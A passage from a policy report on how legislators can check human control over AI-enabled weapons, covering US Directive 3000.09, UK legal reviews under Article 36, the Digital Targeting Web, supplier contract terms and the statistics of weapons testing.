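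### The American directive on weapons

The United States regulates fewer systems but sets out a more specific procedure. The current published version of Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. All American weapons go through testing and management review. When it released the revision, the department explained that the directive adds a review of autonomous weapons by senior officials before development and deployment, unless the weapon is exempt.

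Officials first have to classify the weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Lords committee defined a "fully" autonomous one. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review, provided that it has no autonomous mode. Some autonomous weapons are exempt too:

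- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again by engaging objects and not people;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Phalanx falls under the first of these exemptions. The example munition falls under none of them, because it searches for vehicles to destroy, so it would need the senior review. Its makers could avoid the review by requiring an operator to approve each target, but only if the munition could not choose a target itself after losing its radio link. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons should not apply even if a commander sends the munition against one tank company that scouts have already found, because the same munition can search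 an area unaided.

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must find that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement. The weapon must be designed to finish its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The designers must have reduced the chance of failures and tampering, there must be a plan for realistic tests, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

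Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief on the panel. The reviewers now need test results rather than a test plan, adequate training and procedures for operators, and a completed legal review. This second approval gives a legislator much better evidence than the first. By then, testers should have observed whether the munition disarms itself after half an hour, a limit that existed only in the specification when development started.

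The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver may be justified if, for instance, troops are under attack from a new kind of drone and the only defence is a weapon the panel has not yet seen. But the weapon is then used without the panel's approval, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to tell the public.

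Directive 3000.09 also does not rule out any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw its 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Politicians misread the directive if they cite it as proof that the United States will not build some kind of autonomous weapon.

The 2023 text may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have been published. The memorandum's stated aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth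 what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he said the existing procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical limit, allow people to stop an attack and resist enemy tampering.

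There are reasonable arguments for revising the directive. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. That would bring more systems under review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also describes the update as a chance to tighten the definitions. But an update could equally widen the exemptions, which would reduce the number of senior reviews without making any weapon safer. Legislators who compare approvals across years therefore need to know which version of the rules applied.

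### Whether anyone followed the rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, checked whether Pentagon AI projects follow one of the department's policies. Its report, published on 14 October 2026, covers ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. The GAO asked one official from each project about six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ reports the results in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

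Most of the officials had at least begun to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although the tenets encourage monitoring. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had hired only three, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the remaining posts.

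Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the other 290 or more, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the officials were describing their own work. The tenets come from a memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a binding department instruction, so the findings don't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, because a team that looks for risks should find some.

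The review also shows why written policies are useful. If the Pentagon had not written down its standards, the GAO could not have reported that four projects departed from them. Given the right records, a legislator can check projects against JSP 936 or Directive 3000.09 in the same way.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, with the date and software version | Officials reviewed this version before anyone used it | The manufacturer has since changed the software and nobody resubmitted it |
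| Refusals, withdrawals and projects sent back | Reviewers can stop or change a weapon | A count of zero may mean lax reviewers, or teams that drop weak projects early |
| Conditions attached to approvals | What worried the reviewers | The weapon's software doesn't enforce the condition |
| Waivers, with reasons and end dates | How often urgency replaced review | A waiver continues after the emergency has ended |
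| Exemptions, by category | How many weapons never reached the reviewers | The team that wants the exemption also decides whether it applies |

Exemptions and waivers matter because a government can leave them out of its totals. Suppose two governments each have 12 weapons that can select targets. One sends all 12 to its senior reviewers. The other classifies nine as exempt, waives the review for two and sends only one. Both can truthfully tell their legislators that they completed every review their rules required. A legislator who asks only about completed reviews won't learn about the second government's other 11 weapons, so the count has to start from the full list.

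Conditions attached to an approval are probably the best evidence that the review had an effect. If reviewers approved the example munition only for flights of ten minutes or less, the commander would need to know the traffic over a much smaller area. A legislator could then ask whether the software blocks a 30-minute setting or the limit appears only in a manual. An approval without conditions isn't necessarily suspicious, but a ministry that had approved 40 weapons without attaching any would need to explain why.

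Most of these records need not reveal how a weapon works. US law already requires the Pentagon to report some approvals and waivers to Congress. The British equivalent would be a yearly count of the risk assessments completed under JSP 936, the projects that the senior officers sent back, and the compulsory requirements that projects have not yet met.

### The Digital Targeting Web

Programme documents are another check on policy, because officials write them for colleagues and contractors rather than for Parliament. The Digital Targeting Web is a British plan to connect "sensors" that detect threats, "deciders" who choose a response and "effectors" that carry it out. On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, reported that slides released under freedom of information law described the web as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

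The public account is quite different. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes the web as a decision-support system for human operators. In one of its two hypothetical examples, a ship detects enemy drones approaching a base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down. In the other, a radar detects a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. POST does not say who gives the order to fire in the second example, but it is only an illustration, and the omission does not show that nobody does.

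The slides are evidence that someone presenting the programme thought "autonomous by default" was a fair description of it. This matters because the phrase implies that human action is the exception, while a minister who talks of human involvement throughout gives the opposite impression. But the phrase does not identify which steps are autonomous. It could describe software that passes a radar track from a ship to a headquarters without anyone pressing a button, which few people would object to. It could also describe software that assigns a weapon, with the attack going ahead unless an officer objects in time, so that the officer's silence counts as approval.

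The slides cannot establish what the fielded system does either, partly because little of it may exist yet. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the London defence think tank, the government promised a minimum version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. RUSI calls the web an initiative because nobody intended it to produce a single product. POST expects it to remain in continuous development, so a slide that was accurate when written could be out of date a year later. Presenters also exaggerate, particularly when they want to impress an audience with the system's speed.

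The ministry might say that it needs automation because people could never keep up, a claim that can be roughly checked against the scale of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said that its own system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to POST. Spending five minutes on each strike would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. If officers also had to reject nine candidate targets for every one they approved, it would take about 210 officers, which an army could plausibly supply. Keeping up is harder when targets arrive in bursts, and some of them are missiles that land within seconds. Exceptions for such cases would be easier to defend than automation by default.

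A list of the web's functions, from detecting an object to releasing a weapon, would be a better document than the slides. For each function, it would state whether a person must act, may act or is only informed, and what happens if nobody responds. RUSI recommends that the ministry publish the web's reference architecture, the master plan of how its parts fit together, so that the armed forces and industry can build to a common framework. If that plan also showed which decisions people make, legislators could compare it with the settings on the delivered version.

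It is also hard to say whether "autonomous by default" would breach British policy. The ministry could argue that people exercised meaningful human control when they set the defaults. *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the wording on context-appropriate involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". I think that goes slightly too far, because the policy would at least exclude a weapon for which nobody helped set limits. But if two opposite descriptions of the targeting web can both fit the policy, legislators learn very little about the web from being told that it complies.

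### What supplier contracts can show

Drone Wars UK also reports that 26 companies have won contracts to develop software that supports the British Army's targeting decisions. Each company may attach its own terms to what it sells, adding another written limit on use.

A dispute in the United States made such terms a public issue in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

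The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and an army whose software supplier can forbid a lawful operation has given part of its command to a private firm. Legislators who accept this argument have even more reason to ask what limits the government applies in the supplier's place. Anthropic's reason for refusing also gives them a specific claim to check, whether or not they think the company had a right to refuse. When a manufacturer says its product is too unreliable for a task, legislators can ask whether the ministry has test results that contradict it.

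A contract that forbids a use is weaker evidence than it looks, because it binds only one supplier's product and a ministry can buy from a competitor or build its own. According to Gallego's office, NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. The developer of a model that anyone can download usually cannot see what an army does with it. A ban's wording can also limit what it covers. If a British contract banned "fully autonomous weapons" as the ministry understands the term, the ban would not cover the example munition.

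If a contract permits any lawful use, the supplier's terms will not prevent the government from letting the software choose targets, but this doesn't show that the government plans to do so. If an earlier contract contained a ban and the new one leaves it out, a legislator would learn more by asking who wanted the change and for which project.

Even a clear ban needs someone to check compliance. A supplier may be unable to see into a classified network, and if it discovers a breach, its usual remedy is to end the contract. Parliament would not learn of the breach from this unless one side made it public. Pentagon rules for AI coding tools, though not written for weapons, offer a partial model. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since September 2026 approved services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, and teams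 must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If the contract for the example munition's recognition software included the same clauses, an auditor could check whether the munition contained the version that the reviewers had approved.

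## Legal reviews of new weapons

An auditor who confirmed that the example munition contained the approved software would still need to know what the reviewers had examined. The law requires part of that examination. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts this duty among the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. A ministry must therefore begin this assessment while the weapon is still being designed.

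Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. According to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, some states outside the protocol, including the United States, review their weapons anyway. Article 36 lets each state choose its own review method and does not require it to publish the result. When the ICRC wrote *Review of new weapons*, it knew of only a few countries with formal procedures. It had tried to help the others with Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), which drew on experts from ten countries.

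### How a review runs

The reviewer first needs a description of the weapon and its expected use. For the example munition, that means the warhead, camera, software version and list of objects it may attack, along with the size of the box, the length of the flight, what happens when the radio link fails, and where the armed forces expect to fight. The expected use matters because a review does not cover everything someone might do with a weapon. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, a state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

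Technical evidence comes next. The reviewer asks how often the software confuses a lorry with a tank, how far fragments from the warhead travel, and whether the munition really disarms itself when its time runs out. A lawyer can then work through the legal questions, roughly in this order:

- Does a treaty that binds the state ban this type of weapon outright, as treaties ban anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers?
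- Would the weapon by its nature cause unnecessary suffering to the soldiers it hits?
- Is it indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a particular military objective or limit its effects?
- Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
- Can the people who use it still obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions?

When reviewing a rifle, the reviewer can leave compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions almost entirely to the soldier who fires it. The example munition identifies its own target, so compliance depends partly on its design, and the reviewer has to assess the software's errors as well as the warhead.

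The review ends in a decision to approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions. Many weapons would be lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, so the conditions are often the most useful part of the decision. A lawyer might approve the munition for use in open country but not near a main road.

### Who reviews, and what they publish

The fullest public description of British practice is the Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Three uniformed lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, conduct the reviews at the ministry's doctrine centre, outside their services' chains of command. They review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. Procurement teams must give them all the relevant documents, including live firing results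 and computer models. The lawyers list this material in footnotes so that readers can see the basis for their conclusions. The procurement team checks the draft advice for technical mistakes, and two lawyers sign the final version.

Software that processes target data also needs a legal review, so the lawyers should see some of the decision-support systems that paragraph 182 leaves out. If they decide that an item needs no review, they record the decision. They also review weapons that Britain buys from allies, even if the ally has already reviewed them.

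It also has weaknesses. In an emergency, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later. Each lawyer normally stays for three years, so a ten-year project would have about four lead reviewers. The document contains no procedure for when the project team rejects the advice.

In Sweden, a delegation that includes lawyers and military, medical and technical experts reviews weapons projects under a 2007 ordinance. It can call on the responsible authority to redesign a weapon, consider an alternative or restrict the weapon's use. Australia, like Britain, relies on lawyers in its defence department, and it described its method to the Geneva group in a 2018 working paper. In the United States, lawyers review autonomous weapons at the two approval stages in Directive 3000.09. None of the four countries routinely publishes its reviews.

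A review body that includes engineers as well as lawyers has an advantage when the weapon contains AI. An engineer may notice that nobody tested the munition in snow, which a lawyer might not think to ask about. British lawyers can consult engineers, but the people who check the lawyers' technical understanding belong to the team that wants the weapon approved.

### Where AI strains the method

Suppose that a munition's software mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for an armoured vehicle. Over an empty training range, that error harms nobody. But if the same munition flies over 100 lorries without meeting an armoured vehicle, and each lorry carries the same independent risk, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 39 per cent. A bare finding that the weapon is lawful does not help a commander who is fighting near a road, so the approval has to specify how much civilian traffic it allows,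 for how long and over what ground.

Paul Lincoln told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in 2023 that AI weapons would go through the same procedures as any other technology, including an Article 36 review before they entered service. Using the same procedure is sensible, but the evidence is different. Anyone can test a shell by firing it at a steel plate, whereas a lawyer reviewing an AI-enabled munition depends on error rates that may come mostly from the developer, which chose the test pictures and has a commercial interest in the results. The committee warned in paragraph 79 of its report that when a model comes from a third party, its training data may not be available for inspection. The developer's results also cannot show how the software handles a kind of vehicle that the developer left out of the tests.

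Even an excellent review finds only that people can use a weapon lawfully, not that they will. An approval with conditions does not show that the commander knew the conditions, or that the traffic on the day matched the lawyer's assumptions. The Ministry of Defence wrote that reviews let politicians and the public "be assured that UK weapons are lawful". That may be a fair description of the weapons, but it does not answer paragraph 182.

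The UK Government acknowledged in 2024 that legal reviews do not "sit alone" in governing the use of weapons. It also said that a review helps determine whether a weapon is "capable of properly functioning for its designed purpose". A munition that strikes the right vehicle nine times in ten meets that description, so meeting it does not show how reliably a weapon strikes the right target.

### "Any change" and "material changes"

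A review also describes a weapon only as it was at the time. The Lords committee had asked for thresholds for new reviews, but the UK Government said it would carry out a new review after updates that cause "material changes to the nature" of a weapon or capability. The Government added that reviews are not simple "review and release" events, and that the process would have to adapt to systems that learn.

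The ministry's 2024 reply was a weaker commitment than one it had already published. In 2016 it promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, whereas the 2024 reply covers only updates. If the army moved the munition from Estonia to a desert, the 2016 rule would require a review because the use had changed, but the 2024 rule would not. The guidance page, *UK weapon reviews* (2016), still recorded no revision in May 2026, so legislators can reasonably ask which rule the ministry's lawyers follow.

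Taken literally, "any change" is too strict for software. If the munition's maker corrected a small fault every month, two lawyers would have to sign 12 reviews a year for one weapon. "Material" is too loose, because the project team would probably be the first to decide what counts, and a dangerous change can look trivial. Lowering the recognition threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 changes one number in a settings file, but the munition would then attack objects it would not have attacked before.

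For a time, negotiators in Geneva had a better criterion than a change in a weapon's "nature", which nobody can measure. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their December 2025 draft, asked states to review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Engineers can test those functions. But the draft did not quantify "significant", and the group ran out of time to settle the question in September 2026.

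### Triggers for the example munition

A ministry can avoid arguing about whether a change to a weapon is "significant" if it runs the same tests after every change and repeats the legal review whenever a result crosses a threshold set in advance. The figures in this table are illustrations, and a real weapon would need its own.

| Event | Measurable trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| New target class | Anyone adds a type of object, such as a rocket launcher, to the list that the munition may attack | New review before any use |
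| Retraining or a new recognition threshold | On a fixed set of test pictures, errors on any civilian or protected vehicle exceed those of the last reviewed version by half | New review; below that level, engineers record the change |
| New type of terrain | The planned box has ground, weather or traffic that the trials did not include | Trials in those conditions, then a new review |
| Learning during deployment | The weights on a munition differ from the approved file | Withdrawal of all munitions with that software |
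| Fall in measured accuracy | Wrong identifications over the last 50 flights exceed a number set at approval | Suspension, investigation and a new review |

Engineers can detect altered weights with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If even one weight changes, the code will almost certainly change. Before launch, a technician can compare the code for a munition's weights with the one recorded in the legal review.

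Testers should compare each version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, not with the previous update. If ten updates in a row each raised the error rate on lorries by 10 per cent, the rate would climb from 0.5 to about 1.3 per cent, though no single update would come close to a limit of a 50 per cent rise. Measured against the last reviewed version, the fifth update would exceed that limit and trigger a review.

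Lieutenant General Copinger-Symes gave a precedent for suspension when he told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that, after a serious incident, the armed forces would stop using all similar systems until they understood the cause. That is the right response, but a limit on measured errors could trigger suspension before an incident happened.

Most updates would pass the automatic tests without reaching a lawyer. For the others, the existing provision for oral advice would allow a decision on the same day, provided that the lawyers wrote up the advice afterwards and somebody counted how often they gave it this way. This would answer those commanders who object that an enemy can change its camouflage in a week, and that soldiers may die while an update waits for a signature.

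### Weapons that keep learning

These triggers work only if the software stays the same between the test and the strike. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data before use, from continual learning systems, which keep updating themselves afterwards.

If the example munition learned in flight, nobody would label its new pictures, so the software might have to treat its own confident guesses as correct and adjust its weights towards them. After misreading one farm lorry as an armoured vehicle, it would be more likely to misread the next. An enemy could also show it misleading objects.

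Areej discusses two reports from 2026 of drones that attacked without an operator, including one of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. She acknowledges that neither case involved a weapon that adapted to battlefield data, so the problem posed by such weapons is still mostly in the future.

A lawyer could require the makers to freeze the weights during every mission and treat anything the software learns between missions as retraining. The GGE on LAWS draft proposed a more limited restriction, that states prevent a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. The lawyer could also review the learning procedure rather than a single version of the software, and rely on limits the software cannot alter, such as where and how long the weapon can fly. This might be acceptable for a weapon that only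 learns to fly better in high winds. It is hard to see how it could work for target recognition, because the lawyer would be approving a system whose errors nobody had measured.

### Retraining on Ukrainian battlefield data

Britain may soon have a real case to review. On 24 August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an agreement that gives British users access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors on the battlefield supply its data, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models there, and three of the resulting products are in use at the front, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers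 Labs* (2026).

In September the Ministry of Defence invited companies to compete for up to 12 places. In its announcement, *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, the ministry seeks proposals for software that recognises and prioritises targets, and for groups of drones that adapt their "routes, priorities and behaviours" as conditions change. A drone with frozen weights can still change its route, so adapting in this way need not involve learning. The ministry promises "appropriate human involvement" but does not mention legal review in the announcement. A press release hardly needs to mention it, but the duty under Article 36 starts when a state studies a weapon, and the ministry planned to choose the companies within weeks. Legislators can ask whether a lawyer is already following each weapons project.

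Suppose that the maker of the example munition wins a place. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset of more than five million labelled frames. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay. LB.ua adds that companies must first pass Ukrainian export controls and will have no direct access to the material in the dataset. These precautions protect Ukrainian soldiers and are reasonable. But the maker would presumably return with a retrained model and without the images used to retrain it, so the British lawyer could not inspect those images.

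Published lists of what the frames show include tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, but not civilian vehicles, though the lists may be incomplete. The lawyer should ask how many frames show lorries, buses and ambulances, because software trained on few of them may mistake them for targets. Copinger-Symes's warning about European backgrounds also applies, because training on Ukrainian pictures could make the munition perform better in the Baltic states but worse in a desert. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, so software trained to find Russian tanks may mistake friendly tanks of the same shape for Russian ones.

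The best-known performance figure is of little help here. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports a statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that systems trained on the data help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The figure does not show how many lorries the systems mistake for targets, and a program could find every enemy vehicle simply by marking all vehicles as hostile.

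For example, engineers might test the munition's old and new software on the same 8,000 pictures, half of tanks and half of civilian lorries.

| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks recognised, out of 4,000 | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| Lorries taken for armoured vehicles, out of 4,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Pictures classified correctly | 89.75% | 94.25% |

The error on lorries has tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, although the maker could truthfully call the new version an improvement. Over the road with 100 lorries and no armoured vehicles, the chance that the munition attacks a lorry rises from about 39 to about 78 per cent. Under the government's 2024 wording, the project team could argue that the nature of the weapon had not changed, because the warhead, camera and target list were the same and overall accuracy was better. Under the proposed trigger for retraining, the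 new version would go back to the lawyers, who might refuse it, approve it only for places without civilian traffic, or ask for a higher recognition threshold.

The lawyers could reach that decision without seeing any Ukrainian pictures if the ministry kept its own test pictures that the maker had never seen. They should also ask for a written summary of the dataset, with the number of frames for each type of object, season and camera. If anonymising has removed dates and places, the review should record those gaps. The Lords committee recommended continuous audits and independent certification of datasets where appropriate. Ukraine might allow a British government tester inside the perimeter to do this work without releasing any pictures. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want mandatory testing as Britain invests in military AI. This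 competition would be a good place to start because it is moving so quickly.

### What a ministry could disclose

The Ministry of Defence has good reasons not to publish the reviews. It points out that they inherently deal with classified material on how weapons perform. An enemy who learned that the munition does badly in snow, or never attacks ambulances, would know how to hide from it. Another reason is legal privilege, which lets clients keep their lawyers' advice confidential. If lawyers expected their doubts to appear in a newspaper, or in a court claim against the ministry, they might put fewer of them in writing. Officials might delay asking for advice, or not ask at all, and the reviews would get worse.

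Both arguments are strong reasons to withhold the advice and the detailed test data, but they do not justify withholding everything else. Privilege protects the advice a lawyer gives a client, but it does not cover the number of times the client asked for advice. The government is the client, so it can also choose to disclose more. British freedom of information law lets officials withhold privileged material only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The ministry published its method in 2016, so it can hardly claim that the method has to stay secret.

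A new edition of that document could explain who reviews AI, what technical help the reviewers have, who may overrule them, and which events trigger a new review. Because an enemy might exploit the numerical limits, the ministry could disclose them only in closed briefings.

The government could publish annual counts of reviews, decisions that no review was needed, refusals, approvals with conditions, repeat reviews, and oral advice not yet written up. If the lawyers reviewed two weapons in a year and refused one, a well-informed reader might guess which. Publishing refusals as five-year totals would largely remove that risk.

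A half-page summary of the review would be enough for each weapon. The summary for the example munition might state that lawyers reviewed version 4 of the software in March, using evidence from trials in January, and approved it for use against armoured vehicles, with limits on area, flight time and civilian traffic. The lawyers already list their evidence in footnotes, so somebody could extract the trial dates in an afternoon. If the ministry later announced that the munition was running version 5, a legislator who had not seen the legal advice could still ask whether anyone had reviewed the changes.

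## Test results for the weapon itself

Lawyers who approve version 4 of the example munition's software rely on measurements from the January tests. Test results are also the most direct answer a ministry can give to paragraph 182 because, unlike policies and legal reviews, they record what the weapon did.

### From test pictures to a field exercise

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to start with single parts of a weapon and work up to the complete weapon in realistic operations. The later tests cost more and cover fewer situations.

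For the example munition, testers would begin with the camera and its recognition software. They would show the software thousands of labelled pictures that its makers did not use in training, and count the mistakes. A computer can do this overnight, so testers can vary the distance, the light and the type of lorry until they find where performance drops sharply. The department advises them to concentrate later, more expensive tests near those points, because a test that the software is sure to pass or fail adds little evidence.

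Simulation adds movement and time to the tests. The munition's own software guides a simulated munition through an artificial landscape, often faster than real time, and testers can stage events that would be too dangerous to arrange in reality, such as a school bus pulling out from behind a tank. According to the department, fast computers can examine trillions of scenarios. A slower version runs the software on the munition's own processor to check that it decides in time. However, a simulated lorry shows only the glare, mud and rust that programmers include. The department treats simulation as a supplement to live tests and recommends government-owned simulators, so that the developer does not control both the product and the test.

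In range tests, a real munition with an inert warhead flies over real vehicles on a closed site. Testers may manage only a few dozen flights, but these can overturn a much larger body of simulated results. Suppose the simulation predicted that the munition would wrongly select one lorry in 200 as a target, and on the range it selects three in 60 passes. If the prediction were right, three or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in 250 trials of 60 passes. The department says that a mismatch usually means the simulation's model is flawed, and that testers should fix it before running the large batches of simulations again. Janes reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence and a consortium of companies took a similar approach in Project Zeus, using a synthetic copy of Radnor Range in Wales to generate evidence about autonomous systems, then checking it on the real range over three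 days.

In a field exercise, ordinary soldiers use the munition among vehicles that testers have not positioned. This comes closest to the "operationally-representative conditions" that the Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, calls for. The soldiers' mistakes also affect the results here, so testers have to log them separately from the weapon's.

All of these tests should include hostile interference. Testers who play the enemy hide vehicles under nets, jam the radio link and broadcast false navigation signals. False signals are especially dangerous for this weapon because the commander's box gives no protection if the munition calculates its own position wrongly. The department acknowledges the weakness of such tests, which is that testers have to guess what an enemy would do.

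A separate onboard monitor can reduce the testing needed. The department accepts weaker evidence about the main software if a validated monitor can stop it from doing anything unacceptable. In the example munition, a small program could check the time and the munition's position against the commander's limits, and disarm the warhead if either is outside them. Engineers can test such a small program very thoroughly, but it would not protect a lorry driver inside the permitted area.

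### Sampling, and the missing standard

Arithmetic supports the Lords committee's view that testing every scenario may be impossible. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, traffic, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions among the factors testers must consider, and estimates that these could combine in billions or trillions of ways. Twenty factors with four settings each would give about 1.1 trillion combinations. At 100 flights a day, it would take about 30 million years to fly each combination once.

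Testers cannot fire a shell in every combination of wind, range and temperature, but engineers can use the laws of motion to calculate how it will fly at an untested range. They have no such theory for predicting how recognition software will perform in untested conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that a small change in the input can change a model's output, and that a vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights with no straightforward meaning. Testers therefore struggle to predict how the software will behave in cases they have not tried.

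Testers can use statistical methods known as design of experiments to vary several factors at once and pick the combinations that reveal the most per flight. A hundred well-chosen flights may expose a weakness that a thousand flights in similar conditions would miss. But tests designed to find failures do not measure how often failures will happen in use. If testers make half their flights in fog, and the border region has fog on one day in 20, the failure rate in the tests will probably be higher than the rate in the region. A ministry needs both tests that look for failures and tests that estimate how often they will happen, and it should report the two sets of results separately.

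In paragraph 91, the committee told the UK Government to develop standards for testing autonomous weapons, covering the quality and quantity of data, the interaction between people and machines, transparency and resilience. The government replied that the ministry already had "robust and effective processes" and would review its testing standards and update them "as necessary", but it gave no date or pass mark. The ministry has since begun to overhaul its testing. It offered £1 million in total for new test equipment and regulatory ideas through *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation Phase 1*, a Defence and Security Accelerator competition that closed in January 2026.

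American rules are unfinished too. The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing describes its formal policy on AI as "not yet available" and refers testers to guidebooks in the meantime. The GAO found that the department's testing policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely do not reflect leading practices. As of March 2026, the department planned to revise them by the end of the year, according to the GAO. Until governments set common pass marks, legislators have to ask what error rate was accepted for a particular project and who agreed to it.

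### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the example munition passes over n civilian lorries in trials and selects none of them as a target. If the true chance of an error on each pass is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. The solution, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a small p the bound is roughly 3/n.

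By this rule, 300 clean trials support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. Thirty clean trials, which may be all a ministry can afford with complete munitions, support only a claim that it is below about 10 per cent. If the munition makes one error, the testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support the 1 per cent claim. A clean run doesn't show that the munition never errs. A munition that wrongly selects a lorry once in 500 passes, on average, has a better than even chance of completing 300 passes without a mistake.

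The calculation depends on assumptions that a ministry should state, above all that the test conditions resemble those in which the weapon will be used. Three thousand clean passes over a Welsh range in dry weather support a claim about similar conditions, but neither they nor any number of extra passes over the same range would provide much evidence about how the weapon would perform in a snow-covered suburb.

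The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 300 passes without a failure over ten mornings, but the light each morning decides every result that day, they have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to about 26 per cent. An average can also hide a higher failure rate in one condition. If the testers spread 300 passes without a failure evenly over six kinds of weather, only 50 take place in snow, and those 50 support an upper bound of only about 6 per cent for snow.

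Testers must report every attempt. Suppose a manufacturer puts ten versions of its software through 300 passes each, and every version has a true error rate of 1 per cent. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of completing its 300 passes without an error, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 40 per cent. If the manufacturer reports only that version's result, it looks like proof of an error rate below 1 per cent.

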